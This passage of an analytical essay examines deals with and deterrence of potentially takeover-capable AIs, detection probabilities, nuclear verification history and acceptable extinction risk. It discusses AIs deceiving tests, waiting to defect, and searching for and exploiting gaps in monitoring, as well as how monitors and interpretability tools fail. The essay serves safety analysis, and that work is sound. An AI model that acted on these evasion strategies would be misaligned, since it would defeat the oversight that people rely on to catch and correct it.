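| AI's chance of taking over | Trust needed if humans later identify 95% of defiant AIs | Trust needed if they identify 50% |
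|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 54% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% | No promise is enough |
| 95% | No promise is enough | No promise is enough |

Poor verification can make a promise of reward harmful. If humans wrongly condemned 30% of compliant AIs and caught only 10% of defiant ones, an AI with a 10% chance of taking over would have a 70% chance of getting the reward by complying. If it defied them, it would have an 81% chance of failing to take over, escaping detection and getting the reward anyway. Making the promise more credible would then give the AI more reason to defy them.

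The cubes are an easy case because humans can give the AI everything it wants by giving up very little. Nardo lists several complications that the model leaves out, such as goals an AI can partly achieve, rival offers, and whether an AI cares about what happens to its copies. The model does include the possibility that AIs may not decide purely by calculating their gains. Because they learn from human writing, they might be reluctant to break a deal even when breaking it would benefit them. Nardo expects a credible offer to strengthen this reluctance but says that only experiments can show by how much.

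There is a little evidence so far. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes Claude. They let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time. But the money made no more difference than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have cared about being heard, or it may have been imitating someone who would. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI with a real chance of taking over would behave.

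### Trade instead of payment

Salib and Goldstein would raise C differently, by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans might, for example, trade computing power to an AI for a cancer drug. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and an AI that expected many more would lose them by attacking. Rights would also make smaller penalties possible, because an AI that owns something can pay a fine.

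War destroys resources, so both sides can do better by agreeing on how to divide them. In one example, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both are better off with any division that gives each more than 40%. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 76% to it, and humans could keep at most 24% in any deal it would accept.

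Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which can threaten humans but would run a real risk in attacking them. Humans can control weaker AIs without a deal. AIs that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to accept one, and Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to such AIs. They think the moderate range is wide, though. An AI might be better than people at everything and still prefer to leave some work to them, so that it can spend its own time on something more valuable.

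That argument shows that trade could be worth something to a very capable AI, but the deterrence condition requires trade to be worth more than the chance of taking everything. The AI might also be able to replace people with machines that cost it less.

The larger problem is that the deal could become unsafe over time, because an AI with property could buy computing power or influence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would require them to cooperate with monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but humans would have to detect secret self-improvement to enforce them, so the deal would depend on the kind of monitoring it was supposed to make less necessary.

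The simple condition also doesn't account for an AI that can wait. If q is 90% today and will be 30% in five years, the AI's best plan may be to comply for five years and then attack. Until it attacked, the agreement would appear to have deterred it. So q has to stay above the needed level for as long as the agreement lasts.

*Dealmaking (AI)*, the forum LessWrong's introduction to this research, lists the usual assumptions: the AI can't already win outright, it finds the humans credible, it thinks they could detect whether it complied, and its goals take few resources to satisfy. An agreement with a superintelligence might meet none of them. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) replied "Maybe" to a critic who argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking a deal, and explained that the proposal was for AIs one or two generations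 ahead of those of 2025. If AI improves quickly, the period when AIs are strong enough to need a deal but still weak enough to want one may be short.

Another commenter, Stephen Fowler, doubted that people could bargain successfully with systems known to be excellent at manipulation, and worried that negotiating with an AI would give it one more way to influence them. This is a serious objection to making such deals casually, but a weaker one to fixed offers that a developer publishes in advance and doesn't negotiate. Whether a superintelligence would keep its side of a deal once it could safely break it is a separate question.

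### Only the believed probability deters

In the deterrence condition, q is the potential violator's own estimate of the chance of detection. If governments secretly improve their monitoring so that the actual chance rises from 50% to 90%, they will stop more attempts but won't deter any additional parties. If they convince everyone that the chance is 90% when it is really 50%, they will deter some parties until one of them discovers the truth.

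This is another reason for inspectors to announce their strategy. But an announcement detailed enough to convince a violator may also show it what to avoid, and AIs have particular reasons to doubt what they are told. Transformer notes that researchers lie to AIs all the time, since many safety tests put a model in a fictional situation to see what it does. An AI that has learned this may treat a promised reward or a claimed detection rate as part of another test. A superintelligence might also know q more accurately than its monitors do. They could then gain nothing by bluffing, and even their sincere estimate wouldn't deter it if it had found a gap they had overlooked.

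Humans also have to guess W, C and P. Suppose they think the q needed to deter a certain AI is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 100%. If the actual q is 80%, and the AI knows it, the AI has a 50% chance of attempting a violation and any attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, so the total risk is 10%. If q is 90%, the two chances are 25% and 10%, and the total risk is 2.5%. Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds cuts the total risk to a quarter here, because better monitoring deters some attempts and stops more of the rest.

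That bonus disappears if the party is not deterred. It may overrate its chances. If a q of 80% would deter it and the true q is 90%, but it believes q is 70%, it will try. This is a bad gamble for the violator, but it still gives everyone else a 10% chance of losing everything. Or the party may have nothing to lose, like an AI that expects its developer to erase it tomorrow or a government that is about to fall.

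Suppose nothing deters one AI in ten, so it always tries. If q is 90%, the total risk rises from 2.5% to about 3.3%, and these AIs account for less than a third of it. If q is 99%, the total risk is about 0.12%, and they account for more than four fifths of it.

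## Can a claimed detection probability be trusted?

In the last example, raising q from 90% to 99% cut the total risk from about 3.3% to 0.12%. The improvement is real only if the 99% is right. A detection probability rests on an argument about what a violator would do and what the monitors would notice, and the argument may contain a mistake.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that readers should not simply adopt that figure, because it is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

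**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In one example, that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

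For an agreement, X is a missed violation. Suppose analysts claim that monitors would miss only one violation in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and the monitors would miss 10% of violations if it is, the miss rate is:

**0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001**

The overall chance of missing a violation is then one in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed rate of one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed, so lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would barely reduce it. The table uses the same 10% miss rate for a flawed analysis.

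| Claimed miss rate | Actual rate if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 | Actual rate if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A modest claim, such as 95% detection, is hardly affected. Extreme claims warrant distrust, like the 3 in 100 billion chance of missing a violation that came from multiplying the failure rates of six independent checks.

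Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the theory well, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

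Their main test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. An earlier American collider had raised similar fears, and physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause such collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw.

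In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the report. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so we would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of that report.

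The safety case for the new collider was better because it had three layers. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have caused damage. If both arguments failed, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

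The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a smaller true risk is weak when the estimate is already close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of a miss if the argument behind the estimate is flawed. The formula can show that a claimed miss rate is too low to believe, but it can't supply the right one. For arms control, there is at least some history to consult.

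### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear research center in June 1981. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA said that Iraq had been abiding by its obligations and that the inspections planned for the main reactor would have been "more than adequate" to detect any diversion.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a huge secret weapons program for more than ten years (Goldschmidt and Dalton, *Good News From Iraq*, 2012), so the program was already under way when the booklet appeared. Iraq might have had enough highly enriched uranium for one small bomb by the end of 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*. Even after losing the war, Iraq left its electromagnetic enrichment plants out of its first declaration to the agency. According to training material from PNNL, an American government laboratory, every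 part of the program began at Tuwaitha, a research center that the agency already knew about.

The IAEA's calculations may still have been correct, because they covered only declared material. As Goldschmidt and Dalton put it, inspectors could check whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. The agency's booklet lists secret plants, the route Iraq took, among a cheater's options, but the agency thought other countries' intelligence services would probably notice any significant plant. That assumption failed, and sampling declared containers more carefully could not have revealed plants that Iraq had kept secret.

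*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the overall record of nuclear verification. It cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The older safeguards uncovered a serious problem in only one of the seven, although inspectors had planned for a 90% chance of detection. That one was North Korea, where early inspections found that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted. The safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and foreign purchases by South Korea.

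But the same record contains no known case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these safeguards. The checks may have worked so well on declared plants that would-be violators turned to hidden ones. Baker suggests that negotiators had left that route open because, besides trusting intelligence services, they thought that most states would find it too hard to produce nuclear material on their own, that wider access for inspectors was politically impossible, and that inspectors had no good way to find hidden plants.

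The Iraq case led IAEA members to approve the Additional Protocol after six years of negotiation. This extra agreement requires states to report more of their nuclear work and lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker's review found no known major failure in this stronger system, in the inspections under the INF treaty and the two START treaties, or in the worldwide network of about 300 sensors that monitors for nuclear tests.

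### What a clean record proves

There have been very few known attempts to violate agreements monitored by those stronger systems. IAEA inspectors working under the Additional Protocol found traces of undeclared nuclear activity in Iran. Twenty-six years after the INF treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a missile that the treaty banned. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them itself.

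Statisticians can quickly judge such a record with the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate of 3/n would get through n trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Monitors would need a perfect record over about 30,000 attempts to support a miss rate of one in 10,000, and over about three million to support one in a million.

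The rule is too rough for very small numbers, but the exact formula for the upper limit is short:

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For the two secret attempts, by Iran and Russia, the upper limit on the miss rate is 78%. Including North Korea's six tests lowers it to 31%. The record is encouraging compared with that of the older safeguards, but it can't show whether the system misses one violation in 100 or one in four.

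It may also overstate the chance of detection, because attempts that everybody missed aren't in the data. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few such attempts. States usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, since a secret bomb deters nobody, and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. He also treats the lack of known attempts as some evidence that states expected monitors to catch them. That is plausible, though many states may not have wanted to cheat.

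The rule of three also assumes that every trial is a real test. A party that waits for the right moment gives the monitors nothing to detect until then. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other party is acting in bad faith, and that a party in bad faith would have had a 90% chance of waiting throughout the period so far. A party in good faith always has a clean record. After a clean record, the chance of bad faith is:

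**(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%**

The clean record has changed the estimate by only three percentage points. More clean years help only if a party in bad faith might have acted in each of them. If such a party had a separate 10% chance of acting each year, ten clean years would lower the chance of bad faith to 26%. But if it had decided from the start to wait until year 15, ten clean years would be no more informative than one.

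Good behavior is better evidence when a party had an attractive chance to cheat and passed it up. Developers therefore put AI models in staged situations, but good behavior there is weak evidence if the model recognizes the staging. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers weakened the model's internal sense of being tested, the rate was about 8%, and even this only partly corrected for the problem.

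### A violator that looks for the gap

Even with the same monitoring, the probability of detection depends on who is trying to avoid it. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to break an agreement and the monitors have covered all but one. A violator that picks a way at random has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A violator that can study 100 ways before choosing has a one in 100 chance of finding the gap, and one that can study them all is certain to find it.

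Suppose there are 10,000 ways to violate an agreement and inspectors would detect all but one. Testing would probably not reveal the gap. Testers who tried 1,000 of the ways, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of never trying the undetectable one. They would then report a perfect score, and by the rule of three they could claim a miss rate below 0.3%. That would be a fair estimate for violators who choose as the testers did. For a superintelligence it could be wrong by a factor of several hundred, because past tests sample the ideas of human testers, and a superintelligence would not be limited to those.

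In Ord and colleagues' formula, a possible flaw in the analysis adds more risk for an agreement than for a collider, because a violator has every reason to look for flaws and exploit them. In the earlier example, the monitors missed 10% of violations if the analysis was flawed. If the violator finds every flaw, the monitors miss 100%, and the overall miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

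The violator may also know whether there is a flaw to exploit. It could comply in the 999 cases where the monitoring is sound and attempt a violation only in the one where it isn't. Attempts would then be rare, but nearly all would succeed, so in the residual-risk formula v would fall to 0.001 and d to almost zero. An analyst who multiplied a low v, taken from years of good behavior, by a low miss rate, taken from tests, would greatly underestimate the risk.

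### What a clever violator still can't do

In the example above, even a highly intelligent violator's overall chance of success was never higher than one in 1,000, because that was the chance that a flaw existed. Monitors can lower that chance by adding checks that fail for different reasons, as the physicists did with their three arguments about black holes. If each of three independent checks has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that all three do is one in a million.

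The checks have to be independent, though. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is about one in 1,000, and a fourth check with the same weakness would not help. Three teams that read the same model's written reasoning are close to a single check, while a satellite, a factory's sales records and an employee who might talk have far fewer weaknesses in common.

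The IAEA has long used a check of this sort. When one state ships nuclear material to another, both report the transfer, so hiding it would take two governments. The physical requirements of a bomb also make violations easier to detect. However ingenious a violator is, it still needs several kilograms of plutonium. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, and that obtaining them in usable form is the hardest part of making a bomb.

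He considers specialized chips the nearest equivalent for AI, and in 2023 he was cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on very large training runs. Verification would require an early, incomplete system that governments could strengthen later, as well as inspection methods that protect secrets. He was not as optimistic about algorithms and data, which are harder to track. Counting chips also does less to restrain a violator as the number needed for a dangerous model falls.

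*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI system. A language model computes with numbers and turns the results into words only at the end, so its words may not reflect how it reached them. Mickens concludes that safeguards that depend on a model's account of itself can never be completely sound. He wants a layer beneath them that works whatever the model says, including strict isolation and software that traces the model's output and keeps it out of parts of the computer system that the owners have declared off limits. People design these barriers, so they can also have flaws, but an engineer can examine them without having to judge whether the AI is honest.

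### The price of catching more

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures from Anthropic on the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. After each reply, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assesses whether the conversation involved a harmful request. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated checker classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones.

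Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. The first row of the table uses Anthropic's rates of 78% and 1%. The other rows estimate the effect of lowering the monitor's threshold, assuming that suspicion scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width.

| Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
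| 78 | 22 | about 1,000 |
| 99 | 1 | about 22,000 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | about 49,600 |

Catching 21 more harmful conversations causes 21,000 more false alarms. In the last row, the monitor flags about half of all harmless conversations, which is not much better than flagging everything. Even in the first row, only about one alarm in 14 is genuine, because harmful conversations are rare.

Inspectors usually deal with this in two stages. They run a cheap test that raises many false alarms, then examine the flagged cases more carefully. The IAEA used its 5% false-alarm rate only to decide how many samples to take. Its actual rate was far lower because inspectors followed up each anomaly and traced most of them to causes such as printing errors and faulty instruments. The agency treated the number of anomalies it found as a sign of how much it could detect. The number did reflect its ability to find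 errors in the declared accounts, but the anomalies did not lead it to Iraq's undeclared program.

The second stage takes time. Baker reports that at the end of 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both its standard safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Such delays may be acceptable when a bomb program takes years. If a violation could become irreversible within days, governments might have to act on the first alarm. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, a party that complied for ten years would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

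### How far developers trust their own tools

Zhang and colleagues' figures concern people who misuse an AI. They don't measure how often monitors would catch an AI working against its developer, and a model's assessment of its own conversations would be weak evidence about that. The 78% also measures agreement with another automated checker, which can be wrong. Since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so any detection rate previously claimed for those methods might have been too high.

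Developers have mostly judged an AI's intentions by reading its output, including the reasoning it writes before answering. They expect this to become less reliable. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that more of a model's thinking may now happen without appearing in words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

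The alternative is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had given up its most ambitious aim, fully reverse-engineering the models, in favor of methods that solve specific problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the team's newer tools, which turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One part writes a description of the activity, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

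It does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. The researchers still found the descriptions informative, and confirmed their main case studies by independent methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's testers had lacked this kind of knowledge when Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%.

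Other tools are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to identify the concepts a model is using partway through a calculation. It improves on the previous version mostly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious readings. They ask readers to treat the work like early results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

Anthropic already runs monitors built on such methods, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute says that many monitoring techniques across the field are new, that researchers don't know much about how well they work, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

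The successes so far are also with fairly easy subjects. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's audits could catch a model that researchers had trained to commit overt sabotage. This is a sensible first test, since an audit that failed it would be useless. But it gives a detection probability for overt saboteurs, while an agreement with a superintelligence would need one for an AI that is better at hiding its aims than its auditors are at finding them.

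## How small must the chance of losing everything be?

Even if analysts could measure an agreement's residual risk perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether it was small enough. Proposed limits on risks to all of humanity differ widely. One calculation puts the limit below one chance in 10²² per year, while under one simple model a single gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable. The disagreement is mostly about whose lives count and how to weigh gains against losses.

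### Kent's bound

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found no serious attempt to say how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. The safety reports on the American collider that started up in 2000 prompted him to make one in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003).

The report that Tegmark and Bostrom later found flawed put the risk of the collider killing everyone below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years of operation, and called this safe. Kent multiplied the figure by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Another report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, a revised version dropped the phrase and said it did not try to decide what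 risk was acceptable. The leader of a European safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

These figures were upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that if a bound is the only reassurance, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

To find an acceptable bound, he started from British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until the chance of serious harm was below one in a million per year. The people most exposed usually number from a few to a few hundred, and Kent took five deaths as typical of the accidents in question. He then assumed that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. The equivalent limit for killing everyone is:

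**(0.000001 × 5) / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year**

Kent thought an acceptable risk should be far below one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). Counting future generations lowers the limit further. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, about ten million times the present population, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year.

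The exact exponent depends on how many deaths Kent assumed, and it matters less than his choice to count total deaths. If he had assumed 500 deaths instead of five, his first limit would have been 10⁻¹³. The waste policy also limits the risk to each person living near the site, and an extinction risk of one in a million per year would stay within that limit for everyone on Earth. But it would also mean about 8,200 expected deaths a year among today's 8.2 billion people. A government that accepts a tiny risk to a few people near a waste site has not agreed to that many deaths, so Kent was right to count the total.

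He considered the objection that his method leaves out benefits and found it partly fair. The objection is stronger for an AI agreement than for a collider, because refusing the agreement may also be dangerous.

Kent had less sympathy for the "asteroid test," which several people involved in collider policy had discussed. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year, because nature already exposes people to at least as much. An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

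### Compton's three in a million

An older limit comes from the project to build the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, for *American Weekly*. According to Kent, Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

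No known calculation supports the figure. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, three physicists at Los Alamos studied the problem and concluded there was no danger, even at very generous estimates of the bomb's temperature. Kent found no probability in their report. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, later wrote in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head."

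Compton probably did say it, however. Kent points out that Compton never corrected a published interview that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. The figure is therefore decent evidence of what one senior scientist thought acceptable in wartime, but it is not evidence of the actual risk.

Later writers have reported the number inconsistently. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of 2.9 in a million. He also quotes Compton as having told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this would rule out any risk at all, including the 2.9 in a million that Compton was apparently willing to accept.

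The figure has recently come back into use for AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three of his students at MIT define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. They give Compton's number as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's interview. Tegmark proposes that companies calculate the constant before they build such a system, according to the *Guardian* report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

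The paper does not set a limit on acceptable risk. It describes simple games in which one language model tried to catch another that had been instructed to deceive it, and uses the results to estimate how well people could supervise a much stronger system through a chain of weaker ones. The estimated success rate was about 52% in debates and 9% in war games. These are toy settings, so the failure rates are not forecasts, but neither suggests a risk anywhere near as low as three in a million.

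### Limits proposed for AI

The most specific recent proposals come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year and said the acceptable chance of extinction must therefore be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The same month, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the risk should be no worse than the risk from asteroids, and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

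Russell's limits are lenient by Kent's standard because they treat extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, Kent's method would give a limit of about one in 80 trillion per year. Russell's comparison with asteroids also resembles the test that Kent rejected, although Russell used it to show that current risks are too high, not to excuse a new one.

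Russell also said that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Company leaders have estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A 10% risk spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which exceeds his limits by the factor he gave. If the whole risk falls within the next decade, the factor is ten times larger.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) collects numerical risk limits from other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The table applies each limit to a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people.

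| Limit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting only people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 0.000008 per year |
| Russell | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year | 8 to 82 per year |
| British nuclear industry, "broadly acceptable" | 10⁻⁶ per year | 8,200 per year |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | 25,000 |
| Aviation, for a plane carrying everyone that never lands | 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 72,000 per year |
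| British nuclear industry, "unacceptable" | 10⁻⁴ per year | 820,000 per year |

Regulators wrote the aviation and nuclear limits for accidents that kill at most a small part of the population. Applying such a limit to extinction without adjusting it for the number of people at risk means accepting thousands of expected deaths a year.

AI companies have not adopted limits of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came closest to a number for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it set none for losing control of an AI. Another company left misaligned AI out of its risk criteria because it considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

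Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that affect how likely it is. Many companies also consider only how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model, so the total risk can grow without anyone exceeding a limit. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten models.

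### The same 1% under different rules

These limits come from different rules for making decisions. Suppose an agreement with an AI offers great benefits but carries a single 1% risk of human extinction.

The expected-value rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The mathematician Timothy Gowers applies it in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), writing that reducing the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. By the same calculation, a 1% risk means 82 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Under this rule the agreement is still worth accepting if its benefits are large enough, so the acceptable risk depends on how people value those benefits.

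*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a benevolent planner who can let AI take over the economy, with some chance that it immediately kills everyone. If it doesn't, economic growth rises from 1.75% a year to, say, 30%. The extinction risk the planner would accept depends mainly on risk aversion, which here describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 (the text misprints this as 0.0028%), and about 0.001% if it is 2.

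The planner would therefore accept the 1% risk in the first case and refuse it in the other two. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most of the studies they cite estimate such values for individuals. They warn that these estimates describe how people spread their own spending over time and may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should take.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the years of life that people alive today can expect. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, they might have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if:

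**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below 97%. A 1% risk would be worth taking for an extra five months of life per person. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease and notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

The same arithmetic would favor a drug that immediately killed 97 of every 100 people and let the other three live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve that drug, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important. Bostrom treats the calculation as a starting point. In his later models, safety improves over time and waiting is often best, typically for a few years. He also deliberately sets aside future generations. Even so, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring haste. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

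Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Probability makes no difference, so a 1% risk of extinction counts the same as a one-in-a-trillion risk. If refusing the agreement cannot lead to extinction, maximin requires refusal, however large the agreement's benefits. If refusal can also lead to extinction, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin doesn't favor either option.

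A strong precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell argues that companies must prove their AI is safe and beneficial. He describes a condition that would allow human-level AI only when scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. Unlike maximin, this leaves a way to get approval. But he admits that "safe" is hard to define for AI. A regulator who cannot demand certainty will still need a numerical limit on the risk.

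A fixed threshold sets the maximum acceptable chance of losing everything and rules out any higher risk, whatever its benefits. Regulators often also require operators to keep reducing even risks already below the threshold as far as is reasonably practicable, so that operators don't treat the limit as a target.

| Rule | Answer to a 1% risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Expected value, risk aversion of 1 | Accept |
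| Expected value, risk aversion of 1.5 or 2 | Refuse |
| Life expectancy of people alive now | Accept if success adds more than five months |
| Maximin | Refuse, unless refusal could also end in extinction |
| Strong precaution | Refuse until the risk is shown to be absent or negligible |
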